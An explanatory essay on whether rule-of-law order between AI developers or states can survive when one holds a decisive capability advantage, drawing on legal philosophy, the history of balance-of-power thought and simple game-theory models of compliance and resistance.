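# Can rule-of-law order between AI developers or states survive when one holds a decisive capability advantage?

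## What are rule-of-law order and decisive capability advantage?

In a rule-of-law order, known, general rules bind the strongest party as well as the others, and strength alone does not settle disputes. The most familiar example is the constitutional state, where a court can rule against a minister or a large company and expect to be obeyed. Looser versions exist among states, which keep most of the rules they have agreed with one another, and among companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), which work under laws that governments make and enforce.

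Some people who study AI expect the first state or company to build AI well beyond human ability to gain overwhelming military and economic power over all others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "dominance doctrine". Some of the experts it surveys instead think AI will replace much human labour without letting any single actor prevail over the rest. Others think humans will lose control of such systems, in which case it hardly matters who built them. The question of whether rules would still bind a dominant party arises only if the dominance doctrine is at least partly right, and the answer depends heavily on what "bind" and "dominant" mean.

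### The rule of law and rule by law

At its most basic, the rule of law requires people in authority to use their power within a framework of established public norms, rather than simply as they prefer. Philosophers disagree about what else it requires, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) notes. "Thin" accounts cover only form and procedure, while "thick" accounts add human rights, democracy or private property. The best-known list of formal requirements comes from the legal theorist Lon Fuller, who held in the 1960s that rules should be general, public, prospective (no punishing people under a rule made afterwards), coherent, clear, stable and possible to follow, and that officials should act as the rules say. Procedural requirements include an independent tribunal that hears both parties and gives reasons.

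The thin sense suits a question about power. A thick definition would mix up whether the strongest party is just with whether anything binds it, and either can be true without the other. The drawback is that a thin rule of law can coexist with terrible laws, and apartheid South Africa is the standard example.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron points out in *Faces of the Rule of Law* (2023) that even the thin sense contains two separate requirements. The first, which Fuller's list covers, concerns how rulers make law for other people. The second, which Waldron calls the "constrained state" conception, is that rulers obey the law themselves and answer for breaches before the same institutions as everyone else. A government could publish clear, stable, general rules for decades without ever accepting that any of them applied to it. Waldron (2008) also listed legal equality among the requirements,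 meaning that the law is the same for everyone and no one is above it. In this report, a rule-of-law order must have well-made rules, and those rules must also bind the strongest party.

The rule of law binds ruler and ruled alike, whereas under rule by law the strongest party governs others through rules that do not bind it. Thomas Hobbes thought that no sovereign could be bound by law, because a ruler who can repeal any law that troubles him was never subject to it, since "he is free, that can be free when he will". Waldron treats this as a problem of constitutional design that each polity has to solve. A party with overwhelming AI would pose more or less the same problem for everybody else.

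Rule by law still benefits the people under it if the ruler's orders are general, public and fairly stable, because they know what is required of them and can plan. Some theorists therefore prefer to describe legality as a continuum, along which real systems move in either direction.

### Law between states, and law over companies

All of this developed inside states, and it fits relations between states awkwardly. In the language of international relations, states live in anarchy, which means that no authority stands above them, not that there is necessarily disorder. Hierarchy means that such an authority exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law* describes how anarchy affects law. No general police force enforces the rules, so states have traditionally enforced their rights by "self-help", through countermeasures, sanctions or force. International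 courts have jurisdiction only over states that have consented to it. The United Nations Security Council can authorise military action, but any of its five permanent members can veto its decisions.

Waldron adds that states are both subjects and officials of international law, since they make it through treaties and custom and enforce it against one another. The rule of law traditionally offers protection from government, but he notes in *Are Sovereigns Entitled to the Benefit of the International Rule of Law?* (2009) that there is no world government from which anyone needs protecting. A state with a decisive advantage would change that, because it would be the chief maker and enforcer of international law and would hold the kind of power over other states that the rule of law is meant to restrain.

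Sceptics doubt that law binds strong states even now. Jack Goldsmith's *Law for States* (2008) reports their view that the content of international law mostly reflects what powerful states want, and that these states ignore it or interpret it away where it does not. The international lawyer Louis Henkin, by contrast, observed that almost all nations keep almost all of their obligations almost all the time. The two views are compatible, because a state can comply nearly always if the rules seldom require anything it objects to. Some legal theorists also point to "outcasting", in which states punish a rule-breaker by shutting it out of the benefits of cooperation. Outcasting can work without a world police force, but only if the rule-breaker would miss those benefits.

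Companies, unlike states, operate in a hierarchy. The state above them has police, tax authorities, regulators and courts that can act without a company's consent. Rival developers can sue each other, and a court can enforce its judgment against the richer one.

A system of states is unipolar, bipolar or multipolar according to whether it has one, two or several leading powers. A balance of power exists when no party can overpower all the rest. Many writers have held that law between states depends on such a balance. A unipolar system may still have one if the lesser powers together can hurt the leader badly enough.

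### From a lead to a decisive advantage

When people discuss who is "ahead" in AI, they usually mean a small lead of some months in model quality. These leads change quickly. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by September (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026).

The size of a capability lead also depends on how it is measured. In early October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by only 3 per cent, with scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a benchmark called LiveBench. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported scores of 47 and 65 on a different index, and a gap of three to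 nine months. Newer American releases and the choice of test each explain part of the change. Neither comparison shows whether the leader could make the other side act against its will.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage that a state might gain from AI-enabled weapons. With "subnuclear dominance", it could subdue adversaries in most contests, for instance with a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's infrastructure all at once, but its rivals could still answer with nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also upset the nuclear balance, and its rivals' fate would depend on what it chose to do. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) puts the threshold for a decisive military advantage over a nuclear power at the second level: AI beyond human level would have to undermine that power's ability to credibly threaten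 retaliation.

The usual term for the top of this scale is "decisive strategic advantage" (DSA). The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and defined it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination.

- It is relative to everyone else. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 and would not do so today.
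- It concerns domination, which may be much harder than destruction. A party that could devastate the world but could not survive the reply does not have a DSA.
- It concerns what the holder could do, whether or not the holder would do it.

Other writers have made the definition stricter in different ways. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) requires effective countermeasures against every possible move by an opponent, which is a very high bar. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the opening essay of a series on how an actor might get one, uses a more practical test, the ability to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing one's own. The essay also requires "plausible political will", on the ground that an option no government would ever use can hardly count. This condition is sensible for working out which weapons to worry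 about, but it is a bad fit for a question about law, because the main thing to find out is whether a party that could impose its will would do so.

The early Cold War shows how hard it is to tell a decisive advantage from a large one. For some years only the United States had atomic weapons and practical means of delivering them. In *Superintelligence 7*, a 2014 discussion in Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that this might have been a decisive strategic advantage, had the Americans been ruthless enough to use it. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have defeated it. The United States never launched such an attack. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* recounts that President Eisenhower recoiled from the number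 of people a preventive war would kill. The case may therefore illustrate a decisive advantage that the United States declined to use, or a large advantage that was not decisive.

"Decisive capability advantage" here means a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) that comes from AI. The holder's lead is so large that the others, even together, could not stop it from imposing its will. By definition, this leaves no balance of power. Whether anyone could attain such a lead is disputed.

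### Why a kind master is not enough

The political philosopher Philip Pettit has spent much of his career explaining why the problem might remain even if a party that gained such an advantage behaved well.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines interference as removing one of a person's options, replacing it with a worse one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. A person is dominated when another agent has the power to interfere at will, even if that agent never does. His example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out on politics but lets the worker speak freely at election time. The worker still speaks by permission, which the employer can withdraw. A Roman slave with an indulgent master was in the same position.

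This is why rule by a kind master is not a rule-of-law order, even if he writes down rules and follows them for years. His subordinates can only predict from his character that he will keep following the rules. They have no standing to hold him to them if he changes his mind, and no protection from his successor. Pettit requires only enough security for people to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and he allows that social norms or the threat of ostracism can sometimes provide it where the law does not. But some check on the stronger party must work whether or not that party wants it to.

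Niko Kolodny, Pettit's opponent in the paper, objects less to unused power than to subordination, which means being set beneath another person in a hierarchy. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, a stronger party could presumably end the subordination by refusing to use or endorse its power, but the domination would remain. Someone who favors Kolodny's view might therefore think better of a restrained superpower than Pettit would.

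Andreas Schmidt and MacRae also disagree about whether equals can dominate each other. Schmidt imagines a Wild West where everyone is a perfect shot and nobody enforces any law, and he concludes that they all dominate one another. MacRae, in *Does domination require unequal power?*, denies this because nobody there is anyone's inferior. The disagreement affects how to describe nuclear powers that can destroy one another today, but it makes no difference to a decisive capability advantage, where power is both unchecked and unequal.

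Pettit's theory is about individual people, and he grants that the domination of groups matters only through its effect on their members. So when the weaker party is a state, its citizens are the ones with a complaint, because their choices would depend on a foreign government they cannot hold to account.

### Three things that could happen to the rules

Several states might sign a treaty to cap the size of AI training runs, allow inspectors into one another's data centres, and send disputes to an arbitration panel. If one of them later gained a decisive capability advantage, three quite different things could happen to the treaty. People often conflate them when arguing about AI and power.

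The rules might continue to bind the strongest state. Inspectors would still enter its data centres, and it would comply when the panel ruled against it, even when this seriously harmed its interests. It could not exempt itself at will. Since the other states cannot force it to comply, something else would have to constrain it, perhaps its own courts, legislature and officials, or arrangements that it made earlier and cannot easily undo.

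Alternatively, the rules might survive as a tool of the leading state, which would be rule by law on a world scale. The panel would still sit, but inspectors would visit only other countries, and the cap would rise whenever it constrained the leader. Weaker states would at least know what they were forbidden to do.

Or the rules might disappear. The strongest party would give orders case by case or take what it wants, and eventually nobody would cite the treaty.

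Evidence against one of these is often mistaken for evidence about another. If the treaties would remain in force, the rules would not vanish, but they still might not bind the leader. A leader that nobody could compel might also keep the rules, because it may find them useful. Observers can't distinguish binding rules from instrumental ones until the leader has a strong reason to break one, so the informative cases are those in which following a rule means giving up something the leader badly wants.

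In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom used "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. He thought a decisive lead in AI could plausibly produce one. By his definition, a singleton could be a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic with as much internal variety as a liberal state has.

The existing international order is also an imperfect example of the rule of law. Five states hold vetoes on the UN Security Council, and if Goldsmith's sceptics are right, much of international law is already a tool of the powerful. The survival of such an order can only mean that its rules keep constraining the strongest about as much as they do now. It might also survive in some fields and not others, for example if trade rules hold but limits on weapons fail.

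The party with the advantage may be a state or an AI developer. A state has no authority above it either before or after it gains the advantage, whereas a developer starts under a government that can tax it, regulate it or seize its property. A developer that has left its competitors behind does not have a decisive capability advantage as long as that government can still stop it. It would have one only if neither its rivals nor the state could stop it, or if it held its power jointly with the state.

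## Why have political thinkers tied law to a balance of power?

Writers have argued since at least the fifth century BC that law depends on a balance of power, but they have meant different things. Some meant that law arises because parties who can hurt one another have a reason to agree on rules, while a party nobody can hurt has no such reason. Others meant that existing rules will stop working once one party becomes too strong. The most radical view is that the strong owe no justice to those who cannot resist them, so a party with overwhelming power would do nothing unjust by ignoring the rules.

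Each of these claims could be true without the other two. States might agree on rules because they are equals, then keep following them after the equality ends, out of habit or because the strongest state still benefits. A duty can also survive when nobody can enforce it. Most people think a borrower still owes money to a lender who has lost the only copy of the contract. Many rules will already exist if one state pulls far ahead in AI, so how they arose will matter less than whether they can last.

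### The Athenians at Melos

In 416 BC, during its war with Sparta, Athens sent 38 ships and about 3,000 soldiers to Melos, a small island and Spartan colony that was trying to stay neutral, and demanded that it submit. Thucydides presents the negotiation as a dialogue in book 5 of his history of the war. His Athenian envoys begin by refusing to discuss justice, saying that questions of right arise only between parties of equal power. Otherwise, in Richard Crawley's translation, "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must".

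The Melians therefore argue from Athenian self-interest. If Athens falls one day, they say, it will want others to have kept the habit of treating the defeated fairly. They add that attacking a neutral city will turn the other neutrals into enemies. The Athenian envoys answer that Athens will accept these risks, and that gods and men rule wherever they can. Melos refused to submit. After a siege, the Athenians killed the men they captured, enslaved the women and children, and settled the island.

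The Melians had a point. Athens lost the war twelve years later, and the historian Xenophon reports that its besieged citizens expected to suffer what they had done to Melos. Some of Sparta's allies wanted Athens destroyed, but Sparta refused. However, the Melian argument should only persuade a party that could lose its position. A state with a decisive capability advantage that it expected to keep would have much less reason to listen than Athens did.

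Thucydides wrote his speeches to fit what he thought each occasion called for, so the dialogue is weak evidence of what anyone said at Melos. Its argument for the duty claim also has a gap, because the Athenian envoys show that Melos can't make Athens act justly and treat this as settling whether Athens ought to.

### Hobbes and rough equality

Thomas Hobbes gave the idea a theoretical basis in *Leviathan* (1651). In chapter 13, he writes that people are so nearly equal that the weakest "has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger.

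In Hobbes, equality leads first to war, so his account is not simply a balance-of-power theory of law. Because people are equal in ability, they are equally hopeful of getting what they want. Two people who want the same thing become enemies, and each has reason to strike first. Hobbes writes that "where there is no common power, there is no law", and nothing is unjust either. But equality also gives people a reason to leave this condition, since nobody is strong enough to be safe in it. Everyone therefore has reason to give up the right to do as they please, provided others do too, and to set up a sovereign over them all.

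Hobbes therefore supports the claim that law arises from a balance of power, at least inside a state, but contradicts the claim that law needs one to survive. Rough equality makes people want law, and the sovereign's much greater power over his subjects then maintains it. The result is closer to rule by law than to the rule of law, because the sovereign is not bound by the rules. States have no sovereign above them, so kings stay in "the state and posture of gladiators", with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in neighbouring countries. Hobbes thinks this is less miserable than a war among individuals, because kings who arm against each other still protect their subjects' work.

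Hobbes comes closest to the question of decisive advantage much later in the book, in the chapter *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, where he asks what would have happened if some person had possessed irresistible power from the start. That person would have had no reason to join the agreement. He could have ruled everyone "according to his own discretion", and dominion over them would have belonged to him by nature, without anybody's consent. Hobbes is explaining God's authority and does not suppose that any human being could be in this position. But his case for mutual limits depends on everyone being vulnerable, so it gives an invulnerable party no reason to accept any.

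A state with a decisive capability advantage might not be fully invulnerable in this sense. By definition, the others could not defeat it even by combining, which removes one of Hobbes's two ways for the weak to kill the strong. The other way, the secret plot, is harder to rule out, because the state's rulers would presumably still be mortal and still have to worry about their own generals and colleagues. Hobbes's reasons for wanting law could therefore continue to apply within the dominant state after they had stopped applying between it and everyone else.

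Earlier promises complicate this. In chapter 14 Hobbes says that someone who has given up a right is obliged not to take it back, and that doing so is an injustice. But he adds that such bonds get their strength only from "fear of some evil consequence upon the rupture". A state that signed a treaty as an equal and later became irresistible might still owe what it promised, yet have nothing to fear from breaking its word. It isn't obvious that Hobbes can call such a breach unjust, since he says in chapter 13 that there is no injustice where there is no common power. Still, he clearly distinguishes having an obligation from being moved by it.

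### Hume's weak creatures

The clearest statement of the duty claim is a thought experiment in David Hume's *Enquiries Concerning the Human Understanding and Concerning the Principles of Morals*. In section III of the second enquiry, published in 1751, Hume argues that justice, by which he mainly means respect for property and agreements, exists only because it is useful to society.

Hume tests this by imagining conditions in which justice would be useless. Nobody would bother to divide things into mine and yours if nature supplied everything in unlimited amounts, or if everyone cared about their neighbours as much as themselves. At the other extreme, survivors of a shipwreck may grab whatever will save them, no matter who owns it, and a decent man who falls among ruffians may arm himself with any sword he can find. In each case, he thinks, the obligation to be just lapses because justice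 is no longer useful.

Hume then varies strength, imagining a rational species living among us, so much weaker in body and mind that they could not resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. The laws of humanity would bind us to give them "gentle usage", but we "should not, properly speaking, lie under any restraint of justice with regard to them", and they could hold no rights or property against us. "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions", and our compassion would be the only check on what we did. He concludes that this could not be called a society, because society "supposes a degree of equality".

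Hume's claim concerns both how justice arises and whether anyone has a duty to follow it. The rules would never develop between such unequal parties, and because Hume thinks justice consists of useful rules, the strong would not be violating it. He also says that making justice useless would "suspend its obligation", which suggests that an existing duty could disappear. If all this is right, a state that became strong enough would no longer have duties of justice to other states, though it would still have to be kind to them.

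There are several reasons to resist that conclusion, some of them from Hume himself. His condition is extremely strict, because the creatures must be unable to make us feel *any* effect of their resentment. A decisive capability advantage requires only that others be unable to stop its holder from imposing its will. States that would certainly lose might still be able to hurt the winner, and on Hume's account justice could then still have some use. None of the human cases he considers clearly meets the condition. He writes that men, when united, are strong enough to keep women in subjection, but that women are commonly able to break up the alliance against them. He also says that European superiority over the native peoples of the Americas "tempted us to imagine" ourselves masters over helpless creatures, and the wording suggests that Europeans were wrong.

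That last example also counts against gentle usage as a safeguard. Hume says the Europeans threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". Humanity was supposed to protect the weak where justice did not apply, but it failed in the largest real case he mentions. Even if it had held, the weak would have been safe only as long as the strong stayed kind, like people living under Pettit's kind master.

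Hume's way of counting usefulness also has a problem. Rules against robbing or killing the weak creatures would be very useful to the creatures. He can call such rules "totally useless" only by leaving the creatures out of the public whose benefit matters, and he leaves them out because they are weak. This fits badly with section V of the same work, where he rejects the theory that all morality comes from self-love and insists that we care about what is useful to others. A reader who accepts section V might well extend justice to the creatures.

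### Equilibrium and the law of nations

Lawyers applied the idea to states. Miloš Vec notes in *De-Juridifying 'Balance of Power'* (2011) that between the peace treaties of Utrecht in 1713 and Vienna in 1815, writers treated the balance of power as a legal as well as a political principle. Britain's Mutiny Act, under which Parliament maintained an army, mentioned the balance from 1726 until 1867, according to Alfred Vagts and Detlev Vagts in *The Balance of Power in International Law* (1979). They write that between 1648 and 1914 some jurists regarded the balance as part of international law, others as a precondition for it, and others as an obstacle to it.

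The best-known statement that law requires a balance of power is in Lassa Oppenheim's student textbook *International Law* (1905). Oppenheim writes that a law of nations "can exist only if there is an equilibrium, a balance of power" among its members, and calls this the "first and principal" of five lessons from the history of the subject. He argues that because there is no authority above states and never will be, only states can keep one another in check. If they can't, the rules have no force, because a state that had become more powerful than all the others would ignore the law when it pleased. He cites the reigns of Louis XIV and Napoleon as evidence.

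This is mainly a claim about survival, and its historical support is thin. Coalitions contained Louis and defeated Napoleon, so neither had a decisive advantage. Both show that an ambitious state may break rules when it thinks it can get away with it. They tell us rather little about what a state would do once there was nobody left to resist it, since it would also have less to fear and perhaps less to gain from further conquest. (The longer record of dominant states comes later.)

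In his fifth lesson, however, Oppenheim says that the growth of international law depends chiefly on public morality and economic interests, and he is confident that both will keep strengthening it. Neither obviously disappears when one state becomes very strong. He seems to think they can improve law that a balance of power already sustains but can't replace the balance, and he doesn't explain why. The second edition, in 1912, added that the balance was a principle of politics and not of law, and later editions dropped the remark, as Vagts and Vagts point out.

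Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the realist school, which explains international politics through power and interest, argued for a weaker version of Oppenheim's idea after 1945. He wrote that international law is absent where there is "neither community of interests nor balance of power" (quoted in E-International Relations' *E.H. Carr, Hans J. Morgenthau, and International Law*). Taken literally, this means that law needs at least one of the two, so a dominant state could remain inside a legal order with weaker states as long as their interests overlapped enough.

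Morgenthau also thought that states follow the great majority of international rules without being forced to, because doing so is in their interest. Enforcement becomes a serious problem only when a rule directly affects the relative power of the states concerned. The outcome then depends on how strong the violator and the victim are, and a small state needs powerful allies. Morgenthau's view is a better guide than Oppenheim's to what might happen under a decisive capability advantage. States would probably still follow postal conventions, but a treaty limiting the size of AI training runs would be at risk because its purpose is to affect relative power.

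Rein Müllerson (2016), a former president of the Institut de Droit International, an association of international lawyers, argues in *Putting Anarchy in Order* that having several great powers is necessary but not sufficient for international law. Inside a state, the separation of powers stops any one branch from becoming absolute, and he thinks rival powers restrain one another in the same way. He also notes that modern international law took shape in Europe after 1648, among roughly equal states that no single ruler controlled. This suggests that a balance of power helped international law develop, but much else changed in Europe in the same period, including the rise of centralised states that could make and keep treaties.

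Müllerson thinks that under a single dominant power, law that emerges from bargaining among states would vanish, and the dominant state would dictate both the content and the interpretation of whatever replaced it. In the terms used here, he is predicting rule by law. He does not say that all law would vanish; empires have legal systems. His reading of recent events calls for some caution because he was writing in a Russian foreign-policy journal and blames Washington for undermining the rules after the Cold War. He also concedes that states often broke the bans on intervention and the use of force during the Cold War, when power was balanced, and that fear of nuclear destruction did more than law to keep the peace.

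### Jurists who thought the balance an obstacle

Keeping a balance of power sometimes means attacking a state that has done nothing illegal. Francis Bacon accepted this in 1624 when he argued for war with Spain. He held that a justified fear was sufficient cause for preventive war, which is war begun to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Hugo Grotius, whose 1625 treatise is the usual starting point for modern international law, denied that fear of a neighbour's growing strength gave anyone a right to attack.

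Preventive war poses a dilemma for people who want both law and a balance of power. If the law forbids it, states may have no lawful way to restore a balance that one of them has upset by growing peacefully. If the law allows it, any state that grows quickly becomes a lawful target. Vagts and Vagts report that the nineteenth-century American jurist Henry Wheaton reviewed past interventions in the name of the balance and could find no fixed principle to serve as a general rule. This is a serious complaint because generality is part of even the thinnest account of the rule of law.

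The balance could also harm weaker states. Travers Twiss, a British jurist whom Müllerson quotes, thought that a balance built on treaties protected small states in particular, because a threatened state could find a protector among its enemy's rivals. The Italian jurist Pasquale Fiore thought that it hurt them, and pointed to Italy's loss of Nice and Savoy to France. In a worse case, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept roughly level with one another by dividing Poland between them from 1772 to 1795. Twiss is probably right when the great powers are competing over a small state, and Fiore when they can agree on how to share it.

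Other critics doubted that a balance of power even kept the peace. Johann von Justi called it a chimera in 1758 and attributed the doctrine to envy, though he was defending Frederick the Great, whose Prussia had done much to upset the balance. The Norwegian historian Christian Lange described the First World War as the logical result of the policy of equilibrium. Woodrow Wilson wanted to replace the balance of power with "a community of power".

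I'm not sure these criticisms weaken Oppenheim's argument much, though, and he could have accepted most of them. Law may depend on a balance of power even if that balance is dangerous, unfair to small states and sometimes maintained by illegal means.

### Is justice owed to the weak anyway?

Immanuel Kant thought little of the balance of power. In a 1793 essay he compared it to a house, in a story he credited to Swift, that was so perfectly balanced that it fell down when a sparrow landed on it. More importantly, he did not think that duties depended on the other party's strength. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he condemned European powers for treating inhabited lands overseas as if they belonged to no one. Hume had discussed much the same events, and for Kant the inhabitants' inability to resist did not reduce what Europeans owed them.

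Yet in the same work Kant preferred many separate states to one that had absorbed the rest. He believed that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, and that a universal monarchy would end in despotism and then anarchy. So he rejected the duty claim but accepted something close to the survival claim.

John Rawls usually sides with Kant. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he asks which principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Someone who might turn out to be weak would not choose a rule that let the strong take what they liked, and Rawls denies that dividing things according to each party's power to threaten is a conception of justice. But he also takes from Hume a list of the conditions under which questions of justice arise, one of which is that people are similar enough in their powers that none can dominate the rest.

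Martha Nussbaum attacks the rough-equality condition in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). She argues that theories that picture society as a bargain for mutual advantage have to assume the bargainers are roughly equal in power, because otherwise the strong would have no reason to bargain. As a result, these theories leave out people with severe disabilities, the citizens of poor countries and other animals, or consider them only after the basic principles are settled. She thinks people are entitled to justice because of their dignity, regardless of what they can contribute or threaten. If rough equality were a condition on who is owed justice, a man who became completely helpless after an accident could lose his rights when he most needed them.

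A follower of Hume could reply that the helpless man would still be owed gentle treatment, and that only the word "justice" is in dispute. But the word matters because, as Pettit argues, gentle treatment alone would leave the man living by other people's permission. Nussbaum's position seems stronger to me. Lawyers have generally taken her side on treaties. A 1961 study by the jurist Arnold McNair, quoted by Vagts and Vagts, reports that British governments did not accept that a change in relative strength ended a treaty or allowed one party to alter it alone.

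Kant, Rawls and Nussbaum answer the duty claim but not the other two. They give reasons to think that a state with a decisive capability advantage would wrong the others by abandoning its treaties. They do not show that it would keep them, or that it would have agreed to them if it had been dominant from the beginning. Nussbaum comes closest to disputing the survival claim, because she argues that people cooperate out of compassion and a commitment to justice as well as for advantage. If governments reliably did the same, rules could last without a balance of power, but Oppenheim assumed that an over-powerful state would not act this way.

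## Why does a party keep a rule, and what changes as it grows stronger?

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to examine Oppenheim's assumption. Economists and political scientists use it to explain why anyone keeps a rule that no higher authority enforces. Four of their models help show which reasons for keeping rules disappear as one party grows stronger, and which might remain. Most of the numbers below are made up to illustrate the reasoning.

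### Repeated dealings

Three quantities matter when a member state considers breaking the imagined treaty's cap on the size of AI training runs.

- g is what the state would gain, once, by breaking the rule.
- d is what it would lose in every later period because of how the others would respond, for instance by cutting off trade or abandoning the cap themselves.
- δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the state puts on the next period compared with this one. If δ = 0.9, losing 1 next year is as bad as losing 0.9 today, and losing 1 the year after is as bad as losing 0.81.

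The later losses are δd + δ²d + δ³d and so on forever, which adds up to δd/(1−δ). So the state keeps the rule if

g ≤ δd/(1−δ).

At δ = 0.9 the right-hand side is nine times d. If g = 10 and d = 2, the state would gain 10 and lose 18 by breaking the rule, so it complies. The rule is then self-enforcing, because the state complies without an outside enforcer. If d = 1, the loss is only 9, and the state breaks the rule.

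A large lead in AI would probably change both sides of this comparison. It would raise g, because a stronger state can take more and is more likely to keep what it takes. It would lower d, because the other states have less that the leader needs and less ability to hurt it. If g doubles from 10 to 20 and d falls from 2 to 1, a state that would have lost 18 to gain 10 by breaking the rule would now lose 9 to gain 20.

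Patience can make up for some of this. The condition is equivalent to δ ≥ g/(g + d), so when g = 10 and d = 1, the state complies if δ is at least 0.91. But if d = 0, no state that discounts the future at all will keep a rule it would gain by breaking.

A decisive capability advantage doesn't automatically make d zero. The other states can't stop the leader from imposing its will, but they might still make goods it wants to buy, or be able to hurt it somewhat before they lose. Suppose d is 0.5. The leader would still keep any rule if breaking it gained 4.5 or less. It would break the most tempting rules first, and rules it would gain little by breaking might last indefinitely. This fits Morgenthau's view that enforcement becomes a serious problem mainly when a rule affects relative power.

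The model also depends on the others carrying out the punishment. If ten states each impose a loss of 0.2, then d = 2 and the rule holds. If five of them keep trading with the leader instead, d falls to 1 and the rule no longer holds. The leader therefore has a reason to buy some of them off.

### Restraining a ruler together

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) models this problem inside a state. Weingast argues that limits on rulers last only if rulers have an interest in respecting them, and that citizens can create that interest only if they coordinate. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) turns his game into a laboratory experiment, and the payoffs in the experiment show how the game works.

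A ruler governs two groups, A and B. The ruler can leave both alone, take from both, or take from one and share the proceeds with the other. A and B then decide at the same time whether to resist. Resistance works only if both resist, and each resister loses 1 whether or not it works. If the ruler successfully takes from a group, that group loses 6, but he gets only 3 because the other 3 is destroyed in the taking. If he takes from A alone, he gives B 1 of his 3 so that B won't resist.

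Suppose the ruler and the two groups play only once, and the ruler tries to rob both groups. If A expects B to resist, A should resist too, because it will lose 1 instead of 6. If A expects B to give in, A should give in too, because resisting alone would raise its loss from 6 to 7. The same holds for B, so both may resist or both may give in, depending on what each expects of the other. If the ruler robs only A, B gains 1 by staying quiet and loses 1 by helping to stop him. If B is selfish, it stays quiet, so A gives in.

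Repetition can lead B to help A. Suppose that if B ever fails to help, A will never help B again, and the ruler will rob them both from then on. B gains 2 now by staying quiet (the bribe plus the avoided cost of resisting) and loses 6 in every later period. Under the first model's condition, with g = 2 and d = 6, B will help if δ is at least 2/8, or one quarter. The ruler foresees this and leaves both groups alone.

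In this account, written law helps groups coordinate their resistance to violations. Groups that disagree about what counts as a violation may not resist at the same time. A constitution or pact that spells out the limits makes it easier for them to recognise the same violation and to expect each other to act.

The ruler can also use repetition, though. Cason and Mui point out that he can threaten to rob B tomorrow if B helps A today. They tested this with 378 students in 42 sessions. Repetition reduced divide-and-conquer, but leaders still chose it at least half the time. In nine of the eight-round games where the leader kept taking, only the favoured player had resisted in the first round. In eight of those nine, the leader then turned on that player.

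Favoured players resisted significantly more often when the experimenters shuffled the players' labels every round, so that the leader couldn't tell who had resisted before. Private messages between the two players also helped them resist. In an earlier experiment with the one-shot game, Cason and Mui found that leaders left both players alone in 7 per cent of cases when the players could not communicate, and in 25 to 37 per cent when they could. Students playing for a few dozen dollars are at best a rough guide to governments, but the results suggest that a leading state that could see who was organising against it, and perhaps read their messages, might stop joint resistance well before it was strong enough to defeat the resisters.

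If the ruler has a decisive capability advantage, resistance fails even when both groups resist. Each group loses 6 if it gives in and 7 if it resists, whatever the other does. Repeating the game no longer helps, because resisting in one round brings no benefit in later ones. The groups might still agree that the ruler had broken the constitution, but he would have no reason to fear their agreement.

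He would also have no reason to keep paying B. He bribed B only because the two groups together could have stopped him, and robbing both earns him 6 per round, compared with 2 for robbing A and bribing B. Countries that help a rising power in return for a share of the gains may therefore lose that share once the power no longer needs their help.

In intermediate cases, joint resistance works some of the time. With these payoffs, two groups that trust each other should resist a ruler who robs both if their chance of success is more than one in six. But that assumes a failed attempt leaves each group only 1 worse off than submitting. Reprisals can make failure much worse, as when the Athenians killed the men of Melos for resisting. If each group would lose a further 10 in reprisals, they should resist only if their chance of success is above about 69 per cent. A leader willing to be cruel can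 therefore deter resistance long before its advantage is decisive.

### Promises from a rising power

The balance of strength is fixed in both models so far. But if one state is pulling ahead, the others have to decide whether to act while they still can.

War destroys things the two sides could have divided between them, so there is usually some agreement both would have preferred to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states sometimes fail to reach one. His main answers are that states have private information about their strength and resolve, which they have reasons to misrepresent, and that they face commitment problems. A party has a commitment problem if it can't convince others that it will keep a promise once it stands to gain from breaking it.

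*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) compares settling disputes between states to arbitration. Two parties to a contract dispute would both rather accept binding arbitration than pay for a trial, provided each has about the same chance of winning either way. But arbitration is of little use if the loser can refuse to abide by the result. States could in principle settle any dispute by a lottery with the same odds as a war and none of the destruction, but nothing makes the loser accept the outcome.

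An example shows why a shift in power makes this worse. Suppose a rising state and a declining state divide a prize worth 1 in every period. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the whole stream is worth 1/(1−δ) = 10 today. In each period the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes the whole stream, and the war costs the declining state 1 whether it wins or loses.

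The declining state now has a 0.5 chance of winning, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. From the next period on, its chance will be 0.1 and fighting will be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0, so the rising state will not need to offer it anything to prevent a war. If the declining state waits, the most it can get is the entire prize this period, which is worth 1. This is less than the 4 it expects from fighting now, so it attacks.

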